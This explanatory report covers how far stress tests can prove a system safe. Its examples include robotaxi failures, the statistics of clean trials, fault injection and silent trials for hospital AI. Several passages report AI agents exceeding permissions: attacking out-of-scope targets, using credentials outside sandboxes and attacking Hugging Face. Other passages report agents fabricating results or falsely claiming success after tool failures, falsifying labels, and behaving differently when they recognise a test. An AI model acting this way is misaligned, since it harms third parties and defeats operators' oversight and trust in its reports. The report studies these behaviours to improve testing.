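Waymo has made two changes that address the queue directly. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, which supplies the missing feedback and lets managers act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and lowers the share of signals that lead to a request, the deciding factor in the invented queue. At the March hearing the company also described better staffing for large incidents, more training for hotline staff and a way of sorting urgent problems from minor ones.

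The company would not give the number of extra staff or commit to feeding the city's avoid-the-area messages into its software. Since July 2026, California law has required a human to answer such hotlines within 30 seconds. The city also wants regulators to make joint exercises mandatory.

The next large test came on 4 July 2026, when people packed the area around the Golden Gate Bridge for a fireworks display. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a letter in which the mayor complained that Waymo cars had become "immobilized in travel lanes" by the end of the show. KQED reported dozens of stalled cars. Some had run out of battery, and stalled robotaxis blocked the tow trucks coming to fetch them, according to Mission Local (2026). Waymo answered that it had served other big events successfully, including World Cup matches and the Super Bowl.

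The December changes dealt mainly with one cause, dark signals, but many other failures can trigger the same fallback, in which the car stops in its lane until somebody helps. For example, a warning about dark signals does not help a car with a flat battery that is stuck in a crowd. A team doing an FMEA therefore has reason to rate the fallback separately from the failures that lead to it.

The company acted sooner when heavy rain flooded streets in the Bay Area on 18 November 2026. It paused the service at about 11 am, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an incident register entry, adds that Waymo said it had followed the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. At least two cars still blocked traffic. Flooding was a known risk by then, since the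 company had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, as Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) notes.

Two days after the storm, Waymo issued another recall, partly because its cars had trouble at junctions where a person was directing traffic. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes this as part of a wider difficulty with unexpected situations. The trouble at junctions matters particularly in blackouts, because police may have to direct traffic by hand, as they did at some junctions in December. A car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop is following the wrong rule.

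A common cause can also lie inside the fleet. AP reported that more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026 because of what police called a "system malfunction". Police began receiving calls at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). One passenger saw a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes passengers stranded for hours and videos of robotaxis that other vehicles had hit from behind. Police reported no injuries. More remote assistants might not have helped, because their advice is useful only if the car can still act on it.

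### When the safe manoeuvre does the harm

Stopping in the lane caused the trouble in San Francisco and Wuhan, but having a car in difficulty always pull over can also be dangerous, as a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed. It involved Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors then owned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the collision for Cruise and General Motors and published its findings in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

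A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then classified the collision as a side impact, although the front of the car had hit her. The software's response to a side impact was to pull over out of traffic, so the car started moving again with the woman under it. It dragged her about 20 feet and reached 7.7 miles an hour before it stopped.

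The car's software had both misjudged the type of collision and lost track of the woman, although a camera on the left side still showed her legs. The car finally stopped because the software reacted to the abnormal speed of a rear wheel spinning against her leg, not to protect her. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

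No remote assistant could have overridden the manoeuvre in time. If the car's average speed was half its maximum, it covered the 20 feet in about three and a half seconds.

STPA leads directly to this hazard. Analysts take the control action "pull over after a collision" and ask when it would cause harm. They can answer "when a person is under the car or beside it" without imagining the first driver or the red light. A team using FMEA could find the same hazard from a row such as "collision detector reports the wrong type of impact", but only if they traced the effect beyond "car pulls over", which sounds harmless. A tabletop exercise would have been of little use for the drag itself, but it could have tested what staff did afterwards, such as whether anyone would watch the complete video before describing the crash to the police.

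Hindsight distorts this case as well. Cruise's analysts could have asked the question and decided, not unreasonably, that a car with cameras and laser sensors on every side would see a person lying beneath its edge. The event was also rare for a small fleet. When Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars in November 2023, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's did by early 2026, would have such a crash every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

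The recall changed the software so that the car would stay where it is after this kind of collision. That protects a person underneath but leaves the car in a live lane, where other drivers may hit it from behind and an ambulance may be unable to pass. Which risk is worse depends on what is around the car, so someone has to look, and the natural choice is a remote assistant with access to the cameras. This works well for a single collision, but on a night when every traffic light is out, the collision adds another urgent request to the assistants' queue.

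## How much can a passed test prove?

Waymo's confirmation checks had worked in smaller power cuts before they overwhelmed its staff in the blackout of December 2025. A hospital could similarly rely on a few successful rehearsals of the switch to hand scoring. The number of trials limits what such a record can prove, and most other features of a stress test reduce it further.

### The arithmetic of zero failures

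Suppose the hospital switches from the model to hand scoring n times and the wards start scoring promptly every time. Call each switch a handover, and let p be the probability that a handover fails. If the handovers are independent, the probability that all n succeed is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest failure rate that the record leaves open is therefore the solution of

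(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean handovers, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean handovers. The hospital switches its model off four times a year and has eight true pages a day, so it would collect evidence about switch-offs much more slowly than evidence about pages.

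| Clean trials in a row | Failure rate still open | Time needed, real switch-offs | Time needed, true pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 percent | 2.5 years | About a day |
| 300 | 1 percent | 75 years | 5 weeks |
| 30,000 | 0.01 percent | 7,500 years | 10 years |

The hospital could soon learn from ordinary work whether nurses respond to pages, but it would need drills to test the fallback. An FMEA team that gives a failed handover the lowest occurrence rating, under 0.01 percent of cases, is relying on judgement, because no hospital will run the 30,000 drills needed to support that rating.

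If one of 300 handovers fails, the highest failure rate the test can't rule out rises from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent. To get back to 1 percent, the hospital would need about 475 handovers in total with only that one failure. If the team fixes the cause and leaves the failed trial out of the count, it is assuming that the fix worked.

The bound is an upper limit, so the true rate may be far below 1 percent. Engineers may have good reasons to think it is, such as a simple switch with a long record elsewhere, but those reasons have to come from outside the test.

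### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse, its developer would have to run it for 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

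Even 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies during the test. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20 percent, a developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles can be enough to test the injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety before release by test driving alone, and that safer cars would be harder to assess because there would be fewer events to count.

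Driverless fleets have since covered distances that looked impossible then. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It was already driving more than 4 million miles a week earlier in the year, so it probably passed 275 million within days. But it drove these miles in cities where it runs a taxi service, so they do not contradict the conclusion about testing before release.

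Covering the distance is also not enough to meet the 2016 standard, which requires no deaths. Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. Its cars had about 3 such crashes, while average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. Luck is unlikely to explain that gap, since a count as low as 3 would be improbable if the expected number were above 8. The analysis is Waymo's own, but other researchers can check much of it against public crash reports.

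Waymo reports no crashes with serious injuries or deaths in Atlanta, which it presents as a 100 percent reduction. But it had driven only 8.6 million miles there, so the rate could still be as high as 0.35 per million miles, above the human benchmark of 0.22. The Atlanta result alone therefore doesn't establish that the cars are safer there. In Los Angeles, Waymo had no such crashes in 67.1 million miles, so the rate could be as high as 0.045, which is still well below the human benchmark of 0.15.

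All these figures count only crashes. A car that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything is not included, so they provide almost no evidence about the fallback that caused the trouble in San Francisco.

### Trials that repeat each other

The formula makes a stress test look more conclusive than it is, because it assumes that the trials are independent and sampled from the conditions of use. Waymo's 7,000 crossings of dark signals during the blackout all relied on one pool of remote assistants, so the whole day counts as a single trial of whether that pool could cope.

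The hospital could make the same mistake. Suppose it holds drills on 12 nights with 25 ward nurses each time, and all 300 nurses start scoring promptly. If their success depends mainly on a shared factor, such as whether the group message goes out, the hospital has run 12 trials, not 300. The highest failure rate it can't rule out is then 22 percent instead of 1 percent. Repeating an identical test adds nothing if the software always gives the same output for the same input.

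The choice of scenarios matters even more, because people tend to write variations on failures they have already thought of. In the earlier comparisons with incident reports, which did not involve AI, the FMEA teams missed 38 percent of the failures. Suppose the hospital's scenarios miss the same share of the failures that will happen, and staff pass all 300 drills. Staff would mishandle at most 1 percent of the failures the scenarios cover, but the drills set no limit for the rest, so the overall rate could be as high as 39 percent. Running 30,000 drills from the same list would lower that figure only to 38 percent.

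Staff in a drill expect a fault, which makes each drill easier than a real night. They would surely cope with many of the failures nobody listed, but the drills provide no evidence of how many. A hospital with money for 100 more drills should therefore spend most of it on new scenarios.

### The case for hard scenarios

Stress testing can require far fewer than thousands of trials, because testers choose conditions in which a bad design is likely to fail. Suppose that on one night in 500 the on-call doctor is busy while the alarm queue is full, and that a badly designed handover fails on half of those nights and on no others. It fails on average once in 1,000 nights, so testers would need about 3,000 ordinary nights without a failure to rule it out. Five passed drills under the hard conditions would be about as convincing, because a design that fails half the time passes five in a row only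 3 percent of the time.

These drills do not give the hospital a failure rate for ordinary use. After five passes, the failure rate under the hard conditions could still be as high as 45 percent. To convert this into a rate per night, the hospital would have to know how often those conditions occur. If they occur on one night in 500, they add at most about 0.09 percentage points to the nightly failure rate. Few hospitals have measured that frequency, and the drills would still miss any failure that occurs only on quiet nights, such as a nurse who has stopped looking at the screen.

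AI developers face the same trade-off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on tests of a new model, warns that many of its safety tests use cases that earlier models handled badly, and that the error rates do not represent normal traffic. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking exercises containing a shortcut that they had no permission to use. The older GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4 percent of attempts at its highest reasoning effort, and Astra never did. OpenAI adds that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in real settings.

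Another test in the same document shows why that caution is justified. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it attacked such targets in 2 of 500. The same model had violation rates of 0, 12 and 0.4 percent in three rather similar settings. An operator can't use any of these rates to predict how often an agent will exceed its permissions in a hospital, but the difference between 12 and 0.4 percent is a good reason to write the permissions out in full.

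The number of runs also affects which behaviours testers can see. In a simulated research task, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had falsified them in 36 of 100. If Apollo had also run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about an 84 percent chance of seeing no falsified labels.

### A result belongs to a version

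Adding up trials over months or years makes sense only if the failure rate stays the same, and an update to the model can change it. If the hospital's supplier issues a new version every month, each version handles about 240 true pages. A version that handles all of them without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 1.25 percent. The hospital can combine months only if it has reason to think that the updates did not affect the failure being tested.

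Large changes between versions are common. Anthropic tests its models in a sandbox, or sealed-off environment, that it has deliberately weakened, and most of the tasks are impossible without breaking out. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.1 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 21 percent of scenarios, and its successor, released about ten weeks later, did so in 3.1 percent.

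An update can also make some behaviours better and others worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more often followed instructions to say things it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. In a hospital agent that reports whether it has sent a page, the improvements would be welcome but the decline in honesty would be worrying, and an overall score would average the two.

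Outside testers do not always get the version that is released. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on the Mythos 5.2 system card, says that METR, another independent evaluator, tested an early version of the underlying model that was stronger at AI research than the released one. This makes the test more cautious as a check on AI research ability, but a stronger model is not necessarily more careful.

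A test result can become outdated even if the software doesn't change. A new site brings different patients, and a larger fleet puts more load on the same staff. In the invented taxi queue, a drill with 400 cars would produce 20 requests a minute, well within the 35 that the assistants can clear. Even if the company passed that drill 300 times, 829 cars would still overwhelm the assistants. Similarly, if the hospital cuts its night nurses from 25 to 20, each has 10 patients, and a round of hand scoring takes 50 minutes instead of 40.

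Repeating every test after every change would be too expensive. A team can instead retest only the step that the change affects, for example by testing the scores again after retraining the model or repeating the hand-scoring drill after a cut in staff. This saves work, but analysts must predict the effects of each change and may overlook some.

### Models that recognise a test

Some AI systems can tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The hospital's current model receives only vital signs, which give it little information for making that distinction. A language model reads instructions, records and error messages, and may notice that they look staged. Evaluation awareness would therefore become a serious problem if the hospital replaced its model with a language-model agent.

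The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that some models can tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. It showed 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real uses, and asked questions such as whether the exchange served a practical purpose or measured performance. Each model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. Stronger models have since replaced several of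 those tested.

These scores measure what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, if it answers honestly. They did not test whether models act on what they notice. The real exchanges in the study came from public collections, which may differ from a company's private traffic.

Developers have measured how often models mention, without being prompted, that they may be in a test. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its engineers' past work in a simulated environment. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of them, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the original traffic, which came from several models, the rate was 0.76 percent. In Apollo's tests, which were more obviously artificial, Astra's rate reached 50.6 percent at the highest reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that, given this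 awareness and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Help Net Security reports that in November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this made their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. The clearest sign that it can comes from an older model. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic found the model generally behaved unusually well after recognising a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising staged material, misbehaviour increased in some cases. This direct intervention is better evidence of cause than a correlation would be. Even so, the model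 behaved at least as well as its predecessors. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test merely reminded the model of its principles. That would involve no intention to deceive, but it would still make the test results too favourable.

By contrast, Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). OpenAI's replayed tasks give this some support. Astra had 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the reduction was about 57 percent when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test. Stated suspicion of a test therefore doesn't explain Astra's better record. Unstated suspicion still could, because *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction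 between tests and real use in all six models it examined, and what a model represents internally can differ from what it writes.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes identified real flaws in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only because it correctly concluded they were fake, the 60 violations would be much weaker evidence of what it would do in reality. The institute has not settled this and is running further experiments. It also notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going beyond their task, so a model that attacks only targets it believes are fake could still attack real ones.

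If an agent can recognise tests, the zero-failure bound could be far too low. Suppose an agent recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Of 300 clean tests, only 30 would then provide evidence about its behaviour in service, and the upper bound on its failure rate would be almost 10 percent instead of 1 percent. Nobody knows what proportion of tests any current model recognises, so nobody can correct the bound with confidence.

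More realistic tests should help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a test environment that imitates a coding agent's work inside an AI company, and found that models considered the possibility of a test much less often than in the standard version of the tool. A hospital could do something similar by giving an agent untidy records and ordinary interruptions instead of a neat fictional patient. But if the agent never mentions being tested, that does not prove the imitation worked.

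## Which tests come closer to real operation?

To make a test more realistic, a hospital has to include the real software, live data, the staff on shift or patients. Each of these can reveal things that people in a tabletop exercise can only guess at, but more realistic tests tend to be more expensive and dangerous. The hospital might therefore start by deliberately causing failures in a copy of the system, and let the real model page a nurse only in the final tests.

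### Breaking a copy

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault in a running system to see how it responds. It measures what the software does with a late or wrong reading, whereas players in a discussion assume they know. Engineers corrupt one thing at a time and compare the result with a clean run. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a toolkit that corrupts a vehicle's sensor data in bursts, at up to four levels of severity, and leaves some frames at the start and end untouched.

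Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car crossing a street through gaps between five other cars. They corrupted the information passing from the car's perception software to its control software by removing a car, adding one that was not there, or delaying positions by 0.29 or 0.58 seconds. About half of the 18,356 runs had no injected errors, and roughly 1% of those ended in a collision. Injecting errors tripled the odds of a collision overall. Missed cars multiplied the odds by 5.2 and delays by 1.8.

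These ratios probably understate the effect of an error that actually occurs. In half of the settings, the software chose at random, once per run, whether to introduce the error, with a probability between 1 and 50 percent. Many runs counted as corrupted therefore had no error introduced.

A pure simulation also leaves out the timing problems of real computers. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) ran driving software on a small embedded computer and fed it camera images from a simulated road. The car completed 97 percent of its overtaking runs with 1 percent of the images dropped, but only 55 percent with 10 percent dropped. Its success at following another vehicle fell only from nearly 100 to 94 percent, so a team that had tested only following would have concluded that dropped images hardly matter.

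The main drawback is labour, because engineers usually write each faulty scenario by hand. Yuan and Kurdahi trained a language model to write the scenarios and estimate that this cut preparation time by a factor of 72. The generated tests showed the same trend but somewhat overstated performance at the worst setting, with 62 percent of overtaking runs completed instead of 55 percent.

A simulator contains only what somebody modelled. Nascimento and colleagues simulated one junction with simplified perception and control, and no number of runs could have revealed that stalled cars would delay an ambulance. They consider injecting such faults in real traffic too risky. The hospital's training copy has the same limit. Testers can freeze its oxygen feed, but they will not learn that nobody reads the alarm queue at night unless someone builds the queue and has the night technician use it.

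### Giving an agent broken tools

Testers can corrupt what an AI agent's software tools return. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) record every tool response during a clean run, then repeat the task with one response changed. They tested five agent configurations on 120 scenarios covering 12 kinds of fault. The best passed 105 and the weakest 77. Letting the weakest agent retry raised its score on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10, but its score on stale data stayed at 3 or 4 with every remedy they tried. Retrying doesn't help with stale data because a frozen feed returns the same reading each time.

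The kind of fault also affects whether an agent admits that something went wrong. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, injected faults into 2,100 runs by four agents. When a tool returned only part of the data, the agents asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 38 percent of runs. One agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When the system denied access outright, agents made something up in 15 percent of runs and admitted failure in 78 percent. The 38 percent is probably too low, because the partial-data fault changed nothing in over a quarter of the runs where it fired.

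This supports blanking a patient's score when the oxygen reading is stuck, since an agent, like a nurse, is less likely to mistake a gap for a real value. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) likewise concludes that agents report a failure honestly when they are told about it. But in *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), six models that had been shown a tool failure still claimed success in 22.8 percent of responses. A plain instruction to be open about failures reduced that to 9.3 percent, and a structured rule about evidence to 0.8 percent. An agent that wrongly reports having paged the nurse stops the escalation before any person is involved, so a hospital should test its own agent with its own instructions.

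Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, tested agents that read and change patient records. When faults were injected into tasks the agents had completed without them, the agents failed 32 to 68 percent of runs, depending on the model. One fault was a timeout that arrives after the record system has already made the change. In 60 such cases, one model created 51 duplicate entries when it retried in the ordinary way and 5 when left to itself. If the entry is a drug order, the patient could get two doses. A tabletop exercise could miss this problem, because somebody would probably suggest retrying.

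The researchers' own safeguard checks the record before and after each change, and it produced no duplicates in these cases. But when a new entry was slow to appear, all four models tested with the safeguard failed in all 60 cases. In another set of tasks, the safeguard cut one model's harmful changes from 12 to none, but it also cut the model's completed tasks from 481 to 297 out of 732, a drop that a team counting only harmful changes would have missed.

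Failure counts can also mislead about the cause. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 runs in which an agent relied on a false fact and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the fact in only 17 of those runs. In the other 27, the agent had no contrary evidence to ignore at that point, so it needed a rule to check facts before using them rather than teaching to believe contrary evidence.

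Most of the models in these studies are small or have since been surpassed, so the failure rates will become outdated sooner than the pattern. Mazumder and Lia inject one fault at a time, but a network failure could freeze the readings and block the pages at the same time.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the hospital runs the model on live data while staff care for patients as usual, without acting on its output. Analysts later compare the pages the model would have sent with what happened to the patients. This tests the real data feed, including its gaps and late results, and shows how many pages the model would send per shift before any nurse has to answer one. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* notes that no formal guidelines exist for such trials in healthcare, so vendors may mean very different things when they say a model has passed one.

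Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *P-WIN deployment*, ran a model at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia for 90 days from January to April 2026. The model predicts crises in intensive care, such as cardiac arrests and unplanned intubations, and it assessed each child every 30 minutes. It flagged 73 percent of 99 crises between 1 and 24 hours ahead, compared with 39 percent for the hospital's existing warning tool and 23 percent for staff meetings. The model had caught 80 percent on records from 2021 and 2022, but with only 99 crises in the deployment, the drop could be due to chance. The crises it missed tended to come early in a child's stay, which would be a reason for staff to watch new arrivals more closely.

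Only 4 percent of the model's alerts came before a crisis, so staff would have received about 24 false alerts for each true one. Tweedy and colleagues also programmed the system to reuse the last stored data when a request for new data failed. The same behaviour hides the frozen feed in the invented hospital, and a silent trial is a good opportunity to count how often the system reuses stored data.

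Some models do far worse on live data than in development. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen infant with the condition above one without it, fell from 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys and the image format had changed. After corrections, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a smaller drop for a system of AI agents that read 884 clinical notes over three months.

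Epic's sepsis model shows what can happen when hospitals skip this step. Epic, which makes hospital record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Any of them could have found its weaknesses by running it silently first. An outside validation in 2021 found an AUC of 0.63. The model caught 33 percent of sepsis cases, and 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*.

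Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026) and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. When they set the alert threshold at each system so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. The thresholds ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected. The invented hospital also needs to check its threshold of 70 against its own patient data.

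A silent trial cannot show how people respond to an AI's output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* lists as an advantage that hiding the output from radiologists removed any risk of automation bias, but this also meant the trial could not measure that bias. A silent trial also cannot show what happens once nurses act on pages, because their treatment changes both the readings and the outcomes.

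Withholding a model's warnings during a trial can also be hard to justify. In Philadelphia, the model flagged about 72 crises without anyone being alerted. Staff may have seen many of them coming anyway, and nobody knows how many children a warning would have helped. Still, a hospital should decide before the trial whether an analyst who notices an alarming score may phone the ward.

### Drills that staff do not expect

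An unannounced drill can show whether somebody answers a call for help, which a tabletop exercise cannot. A few managers know the date, and everyone else knows only that drills happen. In the hospital, an actor could lie in a spare bed with a monitor showing 86 percent oxygen saturation while the model's screen shows 96. An observer would time how long the ward nurse takes to report the mismatch and note whether the night manager answers the phone.

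New York City health officials ran a similar test, without AI, between December 2015 and May 2016. They sent people posing as patients to 49 emergency departments, with symptoms and a travel history that suggested measles or MERS, a dangerous respiratory infection. Foote, Styles and Quinn reported in 2017 that staff masked and isolated the patient in 78 percent of 95 drills. Half of the patients had a mask within 1.5 minutes of arriving, but one waited 47 minutes. A discussion would have shown little beyond the procedure that every department presumably had for such patients.

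The drill can occupy staff whom real patients need. The hospital's rapid-response nurse gets a real page about every three hours. If the drill keeps that nurse busy for 20 minutes, a real page will arrive during roughly one drill in ten, so a second nurse has to stand by. Drills can also teach staff to dismiss a real mismatch as another test. To reduce that risk, staff treat every event as real until the observer gives an agreed code word.

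Such a drill usually involves one bed and lasts a few minutes. It tests the start of a response well but cannot show whether 25 nurses can keep scoring by hand until morning.

### A shift without the model

To test the fallback, the hospital can have staff work without the model for a fixed period. Observers record when each ward finishes its first round of scoring, how many patients it misses and how many scores are wrong. The model can keep running out of the staff's sight, with an extra nurse who watches its pages and can step in if the ward misses someone. This protects the patients and gives the hospital a second set of scores to compare with the paper ones.

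The length of the test matters. Hand scoring takes two hours of each ward nurse's 12-hour night. Nurses can probably find time for the first round by postponing other work, but by the third round they have to do the postponed work as well. A one-hour drill would end before then. A one-night test takes about 50 hours of nursing time, plus the observers' time.

Some evidence that manual skill fades comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced an AI system that points out growths. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The centres were busier in the later period, and the study had no comparison group that never used AI, so lost skill may not explain the whole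 drop. But the drop appeared after only about three months, which is a reason to start checking early.

Some skills seem to last longer than others. In 2014, Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation, none of it AI. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. If nurses are similar, they will remember how to fill in the chart but may be slower to see which patient needs help first. Observers should therefore check which patients the nurses score first as well as how fast they score.

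To detect whether nurses' skill is fading, the hospital needs a baseline, which is best measured before the model goes live, while every nurse still scores by hand. The hospital could then repeat the period of hand scoring every six months.

A planned switch-off tests the fallback but skips the escalation and the override that come before it. Its start and end are known in advance, and managers have already made the decision that the players in the tabletop exercise took 13 minutes to reach.

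### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the hospital first lets people act on the model's output on a small scale. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends a silent phase, then a pilot that examines how staff use the system and why they override it, then a study of whether patients do better. For AI agents, *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends a pilot in which a person approves the agent's actions, the agent has few privileges, and staff have already tested the fallback.

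The process can be slow. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation checked a deterioration-prediction model against a full year of patients in 2024. It put the model into service in May 2025 and was still extending it across Duke's hospitals in April 2026.

Only live use can show whether patients benefit. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) reports on 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals in New Jersey, where a model like the invented one alerted rapid-response teams. Mortality fell from 23.1 to 18.6 percent, a 24 percent reduction in the odds of death, or 18 percent after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were. Other changes in care could account for some of the adjusted reduction. If the warnings caused most of it, a slow release also has a drawback, because patients on the wards that have to wait go without them.

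Each stage needs a stopping rule, written before anyone is invested in continuing. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* advises suspending a system when required data are missing or performance leaves preset limits. Suppose the hospital starts with one ward of 24 patients, which should produce about 30 true pages a month. It suspends the model if two of those pages in a month go unanswered for half an hour. If 2 percent of true pages normally go unanswered that long, the rule will suspend the model by chance in about 12 percent of months. If the real rate is 10 percent, the rule will suspend the model in the first month about 82 percent of the time. Waiting for a third unanswered page would reduce false stops but leave more patients waiting.

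The choice of measure matters too. *Validation is not enough* describes clinical AI systems whose risk estimates drifted after deployment, although they still ranked patients correctly and their AUC barely changed. This drift can change how many patients cross an alert threshold, so the hospital should set a maximum number of pages per day as well as a minimum accuracy.

A small release puts little load on the people who support the system. Suppose each page takes the rapid-response nurse 20 minutes. On one ward, the model sends two or three pages a shift, and about 7 percent arrive while the nurse is busy with an earlier one. With all 200 patients and 20 pages a shift, that rises to 56 percent. Response times could therefore be perfect in the pilot even if most pages would have to wait after full release. Waymo's confirmation checks similarly worked until the San Francisco blackout. The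 hospital can partly address this by sending 20 pages a shift to a nurse in a simulation before it adds the remaining wards.

### When the test itself does harm

The connections that make a test realistic also let it affect things outside the test. A training copy connected to the live pager would send the rapid-response nurse to patients who do not exist. With agents, the danger can extend beyond the organisation running the test. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating on hacking tasks attacked another company, Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

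A realistic test therefore needs its own hazard analysis. Before the hospital tests an agent that can order drugs, someone should confirm that the pharmacy cannot receive the agent's orders. Someone outside the test should also be able to cut the connection, and the same person could stop a drill if a real emergency begins.

The table shows which behaviours each method can test in the hospital.

| Method | Escalation | Override | Fallback | Blind spot |
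|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault injection in a simulator | Only if staff take part | Whether the off switch works; with staff, whether they use it | Whether the software degrades as designed | Anything nobody modelled |
| Fault injection in an AI agent | Whether the agent reports the failure | Whether the agent stops when told to | Whether the agent finds a valid way around the fault | How staff respond to its report |
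| Silent trial | No | No | Only how often missing data would make it necessary | All human response |
| Unannounced drill | Who answers, and how fast | Whether staff find the fault and act on it | The first few minutes | A long or hospital-wide failure |
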